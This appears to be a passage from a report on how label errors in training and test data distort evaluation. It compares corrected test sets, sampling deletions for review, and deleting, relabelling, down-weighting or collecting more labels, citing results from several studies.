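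| System | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Test labels corrected a second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 3.4 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| ESCHER | 2.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| ConSeC | 2.4 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

The gain measured with the original labels was roughly half the gain measured with the first set of corrections. The last column is less reliable because GPT-5.5 helped choose which test labels the experts reviewed, so Philippov and colleagues treat it only as confirmation.

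Errors in tests for chatbots can also hide failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular tests and found that errors in the originals had hidden leading models' failures on some elementary word problems.

Correcting a test set doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a test made of images that an earlier model couldn't classify. For 32 percent of the images that came from ImageNet, none of the accepted labels was correct. Yet correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

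Guo recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure. To test a cleaning step, the developer should correct the test set's labels but keep every case, because dropping the difficult ones would recreate the problem in the 80/20 example. Where people still disagree after a careful second look, the test set should record how many chose each label. Without a corrected test set, a negative result such as the one in the Google Play study is hard to interpret.

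### Keeping the evaluator separate and reading the deletions

If the model used to evaluate a cleaning step makes the same mistakes as the model that did the cleaning, the evaluation won't reveal them. To avoid this, Dobles Montalvan and colleagues flagged apps with one kind of model and measured the accuracy of a different kind. Otherwise the flagging model could have removed the very apps that were difficult for the main model.

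A model used as an evaluator may also have learned a test's errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identified test questions that probably had wrong labels and measured how often reward models agreed with those labels. One leading reward model agreed 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. The test may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test. Either way, it would be a poor judge of a model trained on corrected labels.

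People should therefore check a sample of the deletions by hand. When Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang had people check 500 of the ImageNet training images that their method had flagged, only 58 percent had a real problem, even when images with several objects or overlapping classes counted as problems. A sample of 200 is often enough. If 60 percent of the sample are real errors, the share among all the deletions is probably between 53 and 67 percent.

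The readers should also see some of the examples the filter kept, without knowing which are which. In the 2021 study of test sets, experts judged 16 percent of the ImageNet labels that confident learning had not flagged to be wrong, so deleting only the flagged examples would have left most of the errors in place.

Recording why each deletion was right or wrong also helps. Guo examined the ImageNet test images that all 66 models in one group misclassified. Among those that human annotators could settle, 61 percent had a wrong label, and another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11 percent were clear pictures of one object that every model got wrong. A filter that deleted all these images would mostly remove bad or ambiguous labels, but also the hard examples that models most need to learn from.

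### Alternatives to deletion

Once the developer knows what the filter is catching, other remedies may be better than deletion.

| Alternative | When it is worth the cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels | The item is rare or important, and its only label is in doubt | New ratings cost money |
| Relabel | The item has a right answer that a better judge can identify | The new judge may introduce its own errors |
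| Lower the label's weight | There are too many suspects to check, and many are probably correct | Wrong labels keep some influence |
| Keep the label and record its source | The answer depends on who judged the item or what instructions they had | Someone must store the records and protect raters' privacy |

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, compared deleting training data with relabelling it for search models. Each training example has a query, some passages that answer it, and others that supposedly don't. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find passages wrongly marked as irrelevant, and the more expensive GPT-4o to check them. They scored a small search model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked relevant passages, averaged over 16 datasets.

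| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.508 |
| Delete the whole training example | 0.506 |
| Delete only the mislabelled passages | 0.511 |
| Relabel those passages as relevant | 0.515 |

The differences are small, but relabelling also scored highest on a second set of tests, with 0.386 against 0.368 for the unchanged data. By the paper's counts, deleting whole examples removed about half of the training data. The study didn't test randomly deleting the same amount, so the loss of data may explain why deletion did worst.

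Relabelling with a language model can be cheap. Philippov and colleagues paid $866 to relabel their whole collection with GPT-5.5 and $155 with Gemma 4 31B, an open model. On the original test, the cheaper labels were just as good for one of the three systems and about a point worse for the other two. But smaller models could make the data worse in *ARHN* (2026), another study of search data. There, a model with 8 billion parameters relabelled or removed about 7 passages per query, compared with fewer than 4 for a version with 32 billion.

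Relabelling also can't settle cases that have no single right answer. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 difficult words for Philippov and colleagues, and all three chose the same meaning for only 35.5 percent of them. Collecting more labels for each of these cases would be more informative than replacing the existing label with a single new one.

Buying more labels for every training item is usually wasteful if the model only has to predict one answer. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared ways to spend a budget of 12,000 labels. The table shows average scores across three models on two of their four tasks.

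| Use of the budget | Offensive language | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 items, majority of three labels | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 items, with two extra labels for the 1,000 most suspect | 81.6 | 59.1 |

Labeling fewer items lowered accuracy more than the better labels raised it. Extra labels for the most suspect items helped only slightly, and a method that adjusts for wrong labels during training did at least as well on these two tasks. The study didn't measure calibration, where several labels per item are most useful. In simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* found larger savings from choosing which items to relabel first instead of picking them at random.

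A developer with a limited budget should use the most careful labeling on the test set, as Northcutt and colleagues suggest. Collecting ten labels for each of a few hundred test cases requires a few thousand ratings, and the developer can reuse them to judge every later cleaning step.

Lowering a label's weight suits a detector that is often wrong, like the one in the experiment with reliability weights. Recording the source takes the least work if the developer does it when collecting the data. The developer also has to keep that record through later processing. Anthropic's HH-RLHF release keeps the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate folders, but a developer who merges them without noting which is which can no longer explain many apparent contradictions.
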